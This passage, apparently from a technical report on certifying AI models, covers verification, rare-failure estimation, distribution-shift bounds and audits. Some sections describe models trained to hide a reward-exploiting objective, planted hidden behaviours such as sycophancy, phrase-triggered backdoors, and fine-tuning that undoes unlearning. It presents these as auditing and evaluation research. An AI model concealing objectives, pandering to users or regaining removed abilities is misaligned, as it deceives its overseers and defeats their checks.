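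Providers have a commercial reason to hold these outputs back. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. According to Cai and colleagues, researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full set of token scores through an API feature that lets users adjust them, and several major providers then removed or restricted that feature.

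## What does access to the weights add?

A certifier who has the weights can sometimes prove that a model meets a contract for every input in a large set, which is rarely possible with queries alone. They can also retrain the model and see what it does afterwards.

### Proving a bound from the weights

For a classifier that draws a single straight line, one formula shows how far an input is from a different answer. A neural network is harder to analyse because its output bends in many places. The bends often come from the function relu, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

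*y* = relu(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + relu(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

Suppose the contract requires that *y* never exceed 2.2. A verifier, which is a program that looks for such proofs, can try three methods:

1. Interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, its relu is at most 1. Since *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, its relu is at most 2. Therefore *y* ≤ 3.
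2. Linear bounds also track how each quantity depends on the inputs. For *z* between −1 and 1, relu(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative, so relu leaves it unchanged. Adding the two gives *y* ≤ 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 0.5, which is at most 2.5.
3. Case splitting considers each sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ separately. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, relu changes neither term and *y* = 2*x*₁ ≤ 2. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first term is 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 2. Therefore *y* ≤ 2 for every input.

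Interval arithmetic gives too high a figure because it adds the largest value of one term, reached at (1, 0), to the largest value of the other, reached at (1, 1), though no single input reaches both. The bound of 2 is exact, and it proves that the network meets the contract without anyone running the network. If the contract had set the limit at 1.9, the verifier could have returned (1, 0) as a counterexample.

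Splitting on a ReLU whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases, so splitting on 30 of them gives more than a billion. Verifiers therefore calculate linear bounds first and split only where those bounds are too loose to settle the question, a strategy called branch and bound.

### How far verification scales

An annual competition tests such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 of them. The best performers combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

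The largest network in the benchmarks was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its inclusion does not mean that any tool verified it. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because the properties for that network cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

A new benchmark of six image classifiers shows the limits more clearly. Their developer trained them using methods designed to make proofs possible. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images to decide whether any small change to the pixels could alter a correct answer. The table shows four of the networks. A change of 1/255 is one step of brightness on a 256-level scale.

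| Test images | Largest change per pixel | Correct on the original images | Proved correct for every allowed change | Undecided when time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 consists of very small photographs in ten categories. Widening the network built to withstand smaller changes to the images made it slightly more accurate but harder to verify. The network built to withstand larger changes classified far fewer of the original images correctly.

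Each proof covers every allowed change to one image, and the percentages are averages over the test images. If those images are a fair sample, Hoeffding's inequality extends the 66.0 per cent figure to new images from the same source, with a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The result does not cover rotated photographs or images from a different camera.

Transformers are harder to verify. One benchmark consists of two transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, which classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. The number of layers and attention heads had been cut to make verification easier. Llama Guard 3, the safety judge with eight billion parameters, is about 100,000 times larger. Two other benchmarks include somewhat larger transformers, but only four or five of their input numbers vary. A verifier also needs the contract written as a formula about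 inputs and outputs, and there is no agreed formula for a harmful reply.

Proofs are most useful for small networks with few inputs. One set of benchmarks covers nine control tasks, each with a state described by two to six numbers. The networks have only a few thousand parameters, and the goal is to prove that a safety condition holds in every state within specified limits. A guarantee like this might be all an engineer needs for a simple controller.

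A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that AI wrote most of the code. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds its numbers, so results very close to a limit can change. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

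### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Case splitting makes no use of what a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm the weights carry out, and knowing it could make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

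A model that finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so its accuracy can be certified by running it on all of them. A shorter proof might show that the attention layer concentrates on the largest number and that the output layer copies it, and bound the error at each step. The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

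The main obstacle was noise. Trained weights deviate from any simple algorithm in many small ways that the explanation does not cover. A proof has to assume the worst case for all these deviations at once, and these worst cases add up until the bound is useless. Later papers extended the approach to other small networks, including some trained on modular addition.

For larger language models, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a statistical certificate instead of a proof. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these features. The researchers replace the activations at one layer with the rewritten version, using only features from a pool collected beforehand, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then prove that

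*R*(original) ≤ *R*(patched) + *g* + Δ*η*.

Here *R* is the expected loss, *g* is the average change in loss that the autoencoder causes, *η* is the chance that an input needs a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. Suppose the patched model has a loss of 4 bits per token, *g* is 0.5, *η* is 1 per cent and Δ is 20. The original model's loss is then at most 4 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 4.7 bits per token, plus margins for sampling error.

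The researchers count a bound as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. That is a low standard, since uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token with a vocabulary of 50,000. GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all met it. Later layers were much easier to certify than early ones in Llama-3-8B, but the choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small.

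This is a roundabout way to certify the model. To calculate *g*, the certifier must already have the original model's loss on every test example, and averaging those losses gives a tighter bound, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge. They aim to certify the autoencoder. A low bound shows that its features preserve much of the information the model uses to predict text. Because the bound concerns an average, the features could still miss something that matters only on rare inputs.

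### Estimating rare failures without a proof

The weights can also help a certifier estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by sampling. The token probabilities that some APIs return give bounds for one fixed prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how likely it is that a randomly drawn input will make a model rank one particular token highest. They compared two approaches:

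- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token and corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times likelier than it would normally be, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit.
- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal numbers, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare token.

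One version of activation extrapolation splits each activation into the part that makes the token more likely and the rest, then recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 activations give 100 million combinations. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

These results come from small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same benchmark of transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions, which would be impractical for a large model.

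Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, but fitting the adjustment requires the true probabilities, which a real certifier does not have. Their published ranking may therefore rate importance sampling too highly.

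Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten activations passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, the probability of passing six such thresholds is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each stage the program discards the activations that don't pass, copies the rest and varies the copies. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method gave the best results on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model.

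When underestimates counted for much more than overestimates, as they might in a safety test, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. It may still underestimate for a particular token, so it does not provide an upper bound. It also treats the two parts of an activation as independent, which they may not be. Parulekar and Liu's method also depends on a fitted distribution, and the fit is hardest to check in the region that matters because there are almost no data there.

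Angell and colleagues (2026), as described by Parulekar and Liu, estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. They alter the model's activations so that it gives unsafe replies more often, sample from the altered model, and reweight the replies to recover the original probability. This takes far fewer samples than testing the original model. A method by Wu and colleagues (2026) needs no samples because it calculates how a distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. So far it applies to wide networks with random weights, not to trained language models.

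### What a model could do after retraining

A developer who publishes a model's weights lets anyone retrain it. A contract about the release therefore has to cover every model that others could make from it with a given amount of data and computing power. Bakman and colleagues proved that queries to the original model cannot establish whether all of those models meet the contract.

Casper and colleagues warn that harmful abilities picked up from internet text can remain dormant in a model trained to withhold them, and that further training on a small number of examples can bring them back. The risk also applies to models with secret weights if the provider lets customers fine-tune them.

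In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared five attacks that changed only a model's input with six that changed its activations or weights. They used models from which developers had tried to remove harmful knowledge, a process called unlearning. Fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning methods within 16 steps.

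In the same study, the success of tampering could also predict the success of input attacks held back from the comparison, and could give a conservative estimate of it. Tampering is therefore useful even for a model whose weights will stay secret, because it helps evaluators allow for jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. But the pattern has not been proven to hold beyond the attacks in the study, so a new jailbreak could do better than the tampering tests suggest.

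A tampering attack that succeeds proves that a released model can regain the ability in question, but if the attack fails, evaluators learn only that the method they used didn't work within their budget. A certificate for a released model should therefore state how much retraining the evaluators tried.

### Do auditors with more access find more?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a problem in a model and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. The model concealed this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

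Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it.

This result does not show how much the weights contributed, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. Searching training documents for suspicious material requires no access to the model. Only one team was limited to API access, so differences in skill or luck could also have affected the outcome. An experiment to separate the effects of the weights and the data would need some teams with only the weights and others with only API access and the data.

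*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools more systematically. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users' opinions or opposing AI regulation. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. *AuditBench* tests which tools improve an AI agent's results by having the agent investigate the models with different sets of tools.

The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts for the target. White-box interpretability tools helped in some cases, but less. Some tools worked well when tested alone but did not improve the agent's investigations. An auditor with the weights can still run every black-box test, so extra access cannot reduce what is possible in principle, though it can reduce what the auditor achieves in practice if they spend their limited time on outputs that are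 hard to interpret.

Many of the planted behaviours are habits that well-chosen prompts can bring out. A backdoor triggered by one exact phrase is much harder to find by prompting, so white-box tools might compare better on such backdoors.

### A white-box theorem that depends on data

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, the source of the example about the self-driving car in snow, also contains a theorem about white-box access. The evaluator has a probe that reads the model's internals and guesses whether an input belongs to the rare situation in which the model behaves differently. The quality of the probe is

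*γ* = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Sensitivity is the share of inputs from the rare situation that the probe flags, and specificity is the share of other inputs that it leaves unflagged. A perfect probe has a quality of 1, and random guessing has a quality of 0. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate the failure rate in use to within a margin *t*, with a risk of error of at most δ, by collecting

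*m* ≥ (18/(*γ*²*t*²)) · ln(12/δ)

inputs from actual use and the same number from the test distribution.

For a margin of five percentage points, a 5 per cent risk of error and a probe quality of 0.8, this comes to 61,657 inputs from each source. But an evaluator with inputs from actual use can run the model on them, score the outputs and average the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 inputs are enough for the same margin and risk, without access to the weights. The paper's black-box evaluators have no such inputs, so the white-box evaluator's advantage over them comes from the data rather than the weights.

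One problem with the theorem itself is that it uses samples from the test distribution to estimate how badly the model does in the rare situation, which hardly occurs in that distribution. If it snows on one test drive in 10,000, then 61,657 drives include about six snowy ones, too few to estimate the failure rate in snow accurately.

The other problem is an error in the proof. Suppose the rare situation makes up 10 per cent of inputs, and the model always fails there and never elsewhere, so the true failure rate is 10 per cent. Suppose also that the probe has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, which gives a quality of 0.8. It correctly flags 9 per cent of all inputs and wrongly flags another 9 per cent. The model therefore fails on half of the flagged inputs and on about 1.2 per cent of the rest. Srivastava's formulas for correcting the probe's mistakes then give an estimated failure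 rate of 1.2 per cent instead of 10, however many inputs the evaluator collects. The formulas omit the sizes of the flagged and unflagged groups, but the proof treats them as included.

One part of the method is sound and could be useful. In this example the probe flags 18 per cent of inputs, and the formula for the share that really come from the rare situation gives

(0.18 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0.10,

which is correct. This step needs no marked outputs, and 1,153 inputs from actual use are enough for a margin of five percentage points. It could help a hospital that has plenty of new scans but must wait years to learn the true diagnoses. Somebody would first have to measure the probe's sensitivity and specificity on similar scans, which requires labelled examples of the rare situation.

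### The dispute over white-box audits

Casper and colleagues give several arguments for white-box audits, and the easiest to verify is that access to the weights helps an auditor search for failures. For an image classifier, the gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. An auditor with the weights can compute the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass. An auditor with only queries can estimate it by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about a million queries for a million-pixel image. White-box auditors can also alter the activations directly, which triggers some failures more easily than changing the input does.

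The advantage is smaller for language models because text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount in the direction of a gradient. Casper and colleagues grant that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. They also report that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from running a white-box attack on an open model and reusing the result, which an auditor can do without the closed model's weights. They argue that auditors still need both black-box and white-box methods, because the former often find prompts in natural language, while the latter find gibberish that people would be unlikely to try.

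Their other main argument is that internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Tests can produce examples of pandering, but finding none is only weak evidence that it does not pander. The evidence would be stronger if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. In practice an auditor can try only some classifiers, and the information may be present in a form they miss. A capable chatbot also needs to keep track of what users say about themselves, so a classifier will often find this information even in a model that does not pander.

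Two years earlier, Shen had raised objections to relying on internals. One is that the explanations must themselves be trusted. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be as complicated as the model, so any simpler one leaves something out, and the certifier has to judge whether the omission matters. Another is that explanations can mislead readers. Shen cites experiments in which people relied more on transparent models than on black boxes, even when the transparent models performed worse, and were less able to correct the transparent models' mistakes.

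He accepts that internals are especially useful for negative certificates, which describe where a model fails. In his example, an analysis shows that an image classifier uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. One can then predict that it will often misclassify sauce without a spoon and spoons without sauce, and check this with a few photographs. Positive conclusions are harder to draw from internals. Learning that X-ray software relies on the right part of the lung does not show that it finds 90 per cent of tumours.

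Shen also argues that inspection cannot replace running a complex model. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned of bugs in a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Shen grants that inspection can be enough when the model and the contract are simple, as with the two-input network above. His objection applies to audits that examine the internals and skip the tests, not to white-box access itself, since, as he notes, anyone who can inspect a model can almost always run it too.

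*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 position paper, applies similar reasoning to deployment decisions. It argues that evidence about a model's internals is valuable but should not decide whether an organisation may use the model. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how a surgeon's brain works, relying instead on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The paper proposes comparable requirements for each use of an AI system, and a system would have to meet all of them to be approved. Medical AI often falls short on monitoring. Of 692 devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

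*The Open-Box Fallacy* also cites a clinical study by Basu and colleagues (2026), which found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internals registered hazards and how well its outputs reflected them. The paper treats this as evidence that understanding a model does not make it behave well. The gap also supports inspecting internals, because testing the outputs alone would have missed much of what the model had registered. But a contract about what the model tells doctors concerns only its outputs.

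The paper largely agrees with supporters of white-box audits that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective. But auditors would first have to show that their tools can detect such objectives. So far they have practised mainly on models with planted objectives, which may be easier to find than ones that arise unintentionally in training.

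## How does out-of-distribution data extend the evidence?

If a vendor tests its X-ray software on more scans from hospital A, the result becomes more precise but still doesn't show how the software performs at hospital B. A certifier would need scans from hospital B, or a reason to think that the two hospitals' patients and equipment are similar. A test on new data certifies the model's behaviour on the distribution the data came from, and a mathematical bound can extend the result to untested distributions close to that one.

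### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose a tumour's shape and its brightness indicate the same diagnosis in all of hospital A's scans. A network that relies on shape and a network that relies on brightness then get the same score on held-out scans from that hospital. If hospital B's scanner changes how bright tumours look, only the network that relies on shape still works. Nothing in hospital A's data favours either network, so which one the developers get can depend on the random seed used in training, which typically sets the initial weights and the order of the examples.

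D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. They looked for the problem as follows:

1. Train several models with the same data and design, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the seed.
2. Check that the models get similar scores on held-out data from the training distribution.
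3. Give each model a stress test, such as data from a different source or separate scores for each subgroup.
4. Compare the models' results. If they vary much more than the held-out scores did, the pipeline is underspecified.

The last step separates underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong solution scores best on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The marks reflected doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model for those data had to use them. Every well-trained copy would share that fault, and their scores would all fall on unmarked photographs.

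The researchers found underspecification in every application they studied, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. According to *facing failure to generalize*, a summary of the work, they compared eye-disease models on images from different cameras. They also tested image classifiers on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object from different angles and against different backgrounds.

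Evidence from language models is more mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained 45 new models from scratch, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Apart from a few outliers, training was generally similar across seeds, but the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. All three copies reasoned in Greek as intended and at similar length, but the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. This shows that some behaviours depend much more on the seed than others. Accuracy also varied, so the result is not an example of models with equal scores behaving differently.

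Two models with equal scores can disagree on many questions, even on the original test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of two copies of a language model that are each 60 per cent accurate but share only 20 per cent of their predictions, the smallest overlap possible at this accuracy. Both copies are right on 20 per cent of the questions, and each alone is right on a different 40 per cent. If new data had twice as many of the questions that only copy A gets right, and none of those that only copy B gets right, copy A would score 100 per cent and copy B 20 per cent.

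So if the vendor retrains its software with the same data and code, hospital B has to repeat its test, even if the new version scores the same at hospital A.

### Testing on a new distribution

A certifier who has labelled data from the new distribution can bound the model's error rate on that distribution by the exact method described earlier, whatever data the model was trained on.

Tests on two distributions also cover every mixture of them. Suppose the error rate is at most 2 per cent on scans from an old machine and at most 6 per cent on scans from a new one. If the new machine produces a share *w* of next year's scans, the overall error rate is at most

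2% × (1 − *w*) + 6% × *w*,

which never exceeds 6 per cent. The hospital doesn't need to know *w* in advance, but the scans from each machine must stay the same in kind.

A single overall test gives no such protection. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied models that answer a question only if their confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using conformal risk control, a method that uses labelled examples to keep the error rate among answered questions within a chosen limit, here 10 per cent. Their labelled examples were equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, and they then tested the threshold on a mixture in which half were hard.

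With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B exceeded the budget in 47 per cent of trials, compared with 11 per cent when the mixture stayed the same. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, it never exceeded the budget. Separate thresholds worked equally well for Llama-3.1-8B but not for Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence poorly predicted whether its answers were right.

The model itself can change the mixture. Shen points out that a model trained to minimise average loss may serve a minority group badly, and that people in the group may then stop using it. Later data would no longer include them, so a test on current users would make the service look better than it was for the people who left.

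### A bound for untested distributions

Results on tested distributions can also support a claim about distributions that nobody has tested, if these are close enough. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure closeness by the Hellinger distance. For distributions *P* and *Q* with densities *p* and *q*, it is

*H*(*P*, *Q*) = √(½ ∫ (√*p*(*z*) − √*q*(*z*))² d*z*),

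where *z* is an input together with its correct label. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. For example, if tumours make up 10 per cent of cases at one hospital and 20 per cent at another, and the hospitals' scans are otherwise alike, the distance is about 0.10.

Let *E* and *V* be the mean and variance of a model's loss on the tested distribution, and let *M* be the largest loss possible. For every distribution within a distance *r*, the expected loss is at most

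*E* + 2*C*√*V* + *r*²(2 − *r*²) · (*M* − *E* − *V*/(*M* − *E*)),

where *C* = *r*(1 − *r*²)√(2 − *r*²). The formula holds up to a certain distance, beyond which the loss could be as high as *M*.

If a classifier has a 10 per cent error rate and each error counts as a loss of 1, then *M* = 1, *E* = 0.1 and *V* = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For *r* = 0.1, the three terms are 0.100, 0.084 and 0.016, so the error rate is at most 20 per cent on any distribution within that distance.

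For pass-fail tests, one can derive the same result from angles:

1. Represent each distribution by the square root of its density. Seen as a vector, this has length 1, because a density adds up to 1.
2. The angle between the vectors for two distributions has a cosine of 1 − *r*². A distance of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 8.1 degrees.
3. The error rate is also the squared sine of an angle, the one between a distribution's vector and the nearest direction with no errors at all. An error rate of 10 per cent corresponds to 18.4 degrees.
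4. Moving to the new distribution can add at most 8.1 degrees, which makes 26.5. The squared sine of that is 0.20.

Weber and colleagues prove the general formula with the same vectors. The determinant of a table of the inner products between vectors is never negative, and they use this to bound how much the expected loss can change.

The table applies the formula to three error rates.

| Error rate on the tested distribution | Within distance 0.1 | Within 0.2 | Within 0.3 | Within 0.5 |
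|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 17.2% | 43.8% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 25.4% | 53.7% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 32.4% | 46.4% | 74.8% |

With a 10 per cent error rate, the bound reaches 100 per cent at a distance of about 0.83. The error rate and the distance alone cannot give a tighter bound. In the worst-case population within a distance of 0.1, the inputs that the model gets wrong are twice as common and everything else is unchanged.

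Even a model with no errors on the tested distribution gets a bound above zero, because the new distribution may include inputs that never occur in the tested one. The bounds from robust training described earlier cannot cover such inputs, since the χ²-divergence between the two distributions is infinite when the new one includes them.

The row for 0 per cent also shows that a shift can greatly weaken a guarantee of a very low failure rate. Passing 3,000 tests without a failure certifies a rate below about 0.1 per cent on the original distribution, but the bound rises to 3.0 per cent for distributions within a distance of 0.1. Further tests could not bring that bound below 2.0 per cent. Even for a model known to make no errors on the original distribution, the distance would have to be less than about 0.022 to keep the bound under 0.1 per cent.

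### Why any black box qualifies

The formula uses only the mean and variance of the loss, which a certifier can estimate by running the model on labelled data. It applies to any model design, provided the loss has an upper limit. Earlier methods typically required the model's output to change smoothly with its input, and this smoothness is very hard to calculate for large networks.

In practice the certifier has only a sample from the tested distribution, so Weber and colleagues replace the mean and variance with cautious estimates, using Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and a similar inequality for the variance. Their certificates hold with 99 per cent confidence.

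They applied the method to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This gave the first out-of-distribution guarantees on ImageNet that ruled anything out. They also certified a smaller image classifier, a language model that rated reviews, and another that judged whether one sentence follows from another.

In a test of the certificates, the bounds held for the smaller image classifier and the review model under 100,000 random changes in how often each category occurs. The actual errors were often well below the bounds, because random changes seldom come near the worst case.

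In another experiment, the error rate did come close to the bound. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 red, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. It learned to go by colour, so it was perfect on these images and failed when the colours were swapped. If a tenth of the images have swapped colours, the distance from the training distribution is 0.23 and the formula gives a bound of 10 per cent, which is exactly the error rate that a classifier going only by colour would have.

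### How far away is the new distribution?

The certificate guarantees a maximum error rate if the distance is at most *r*, but someone still has to show that it is. This is easy when only the frequencies of the categories change, because a hospital can count its tumour cases. Weber and colleagues say that when the inputs themselves change, one could in principle estimate the distance from unlabelled data, but that doing so in practice is largely an open problem. Comparing two sets of scans directly does not work, because the sets are unlikely to share any scans and the distance would then come out as 1.

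High-dimensional data make matters worse, because the distance counts every difference, including those the model ignores. Weber and colleagues use a simple case in which the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. If the whole distribution moves by a length *d*, the Hellinger distance is

√(1 − exp(−*d*²/8)).

Suppose each scan has a million pixels, with independent noise of this kind in each, and a new scanner makes every pixel brighter by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. No doctor would notice the change, but the total shift is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 standard deviations, so the Hellinger distance is greater than 0.99999. The bound therefore does not rule out failure on every new scan, even though the software may well work perfectly on them.

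One way round this is to compare the scans on a few features, such as patient age, scanner type and average brightness. The distance measured on these features is easier to estimate, but it is never larger than the distance between the full distributions. To use it in the bound, the certifier has to assume that scans with the same features are alike in every other way that matters.

Testing directly on a second distribution solves part of the problem. If hospital B tests the software on its own scans, it can get a bound for patients similar to its own instead of hospital A's. It then only has to argue that next year's patients will be similar to this year's, which is much more plausible than arguing that they will be similar to hospital A's.

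### Predicting performance without labels

Certifiers often have plenty of unlabelled data from the new distribution. One way to use it relies on a pattern reported in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021), which compared many models' accuracy on the original distribution with their accuracy on a shifted one. On suitably rescaled axes, the points often lay close to a straight line. Once certifiers know the line for a given shift, they can predict a new model's accuracy on the shifted data from its ordinary test score.

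Finding the line this way requires labelled data from the shifted distribution. Baek and colleagues showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that these labels are often unnecessary. They measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer, which can be done without labels. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

Suppose, leaving out the rescaling, that one pair of models agrees on 80 per cent of the original data and 60 per cent of the new data, and another pair on 90 and 75 per cent. The line through these points is

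new = 1.5 × original − 60.

A model with 86 per cent accuracy on the original data should therefore have about 69 per cent on the new data.

This pattern has been observed but not proven, and it does not hold for every shift. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image corruptions and for a data set of tissue slides from different hospitals. Models trained on larger and more varied data can also lie well off the line that other models follow. Underspecification is another problem, because the line predicts the same out-of-distribution score for every model with the same original score. If D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests give such models different scores, the prediction must be wrong for at least some of them.

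The certifier can also reweight the labelled data. If long questions are twice as common in the new distribution, the certifier counts each long question in the original data twice. The certifier can correct the estimate further by using a second model to predict the loss on each new question. Both steps assume that the certifier can see every difference between the two distributions that affects the loss.

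Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, examine what happens when that assumption fails. Some differences are not in the text at all, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. Others are in the text but disappear when a model turns it into numbers. Lin and colleagues bound the expected loss on the new distribution by

adjusted estimate + *k* · *σ* · *ν*.

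The data determine *σ*, which measures how poorly the visible features predict the loss, and *ν*, which is larger when the weights are more uneven. The certifier has to assume a value for *k*, which stands for how strongly the unseen differences affect both the loss and the make-up of the new distribution.

For example, suppose the adjusted estimate of the error rate is 10 per cent, with *σ* = 0.3 and *ν* = 1.1. The bound is 16.6 per cent if *k* is 0.2, and 26.5 per cent if *k* is 0.5. Certifiers can roughly estimate *k* by leaving out recorded features and seeing how much the error estimate changes. This is only a guide, because unrecorded differences may matter more than recorded ones. No single default value of *k* is suitable either, since when Lin and colleagues used the bound to train models, the best value was about 0.8 on one data set and 0.06 on another.

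They also tested the method on GPT-4.1, using the MATH set of competition problems and two altered versions of it. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning a problem required. The standard adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so when the reasoning had changed.

Most of the simpler models used for the reweighting detected almost no difference between the original problems and the hard new ones. A certifier relying on one of them would have concluded that there was hardly any shift to correct for. GPT-4.1 itself, used for the same purpose, detected a much larger difference.

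The researchers could see how large *k* needed to be because they had the answers to the altered problems. A certifier with those answers can measure the model's accuracy directly. Without them, the certifier can best use the bound to find out how strong the unseen differences would have to be for the model to break its contract.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

Salem and colleagues also set confidence thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and applied them to ARC, a set of science questions. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B then answered no questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8 per cent, compared with 69.5 per cent when its threshold was set on ARC itself. When they moved thresholds from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, both sets of open-ended questions, no method certified any answers.

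The researchers conclude that the data sets differ too much for thresholds to transfer, but some of these failures have a simpler explanation. The models were too weak to answer more than a tiny share of MMLU-Pro within a 10 per cent error limit, even without a shift in the data, so there was little certified behaviour to transfer. Even thresholds set on up to 500 labelled TriviaQA questions certified nothing on that data set, which suggests that transfer was not the only obstacle there.

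Changing the prompt caused a more dangerous failure than a threshold that blocks every answer, which is useless but safe. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B the same ARC questions with a prompt to reason step by step, the error rate under the old threshold was 20.3 per cent, twice the allowed rate. Setting a new threshold with the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7 per cent, but the model then answered only 36 per cent of the questions instead of 67 per cent.

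Small labelled samples from the new distribution were more useful than large ones from the old. With 25 labelled ARC questions, Llama-3.1-8B could not answer anything, because even with no errors on those 25 the upper bound on its error rate is 11.3 per cent, which is too high. With 100 labelled questions it answered 55.9 per cent of questions, and with 500 it answered 70.4 per cent. Adding the MMLU-Pro data from the old distribution to those 500 reduced the share to 41.7 per cent.

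### Tests that a model can recognise

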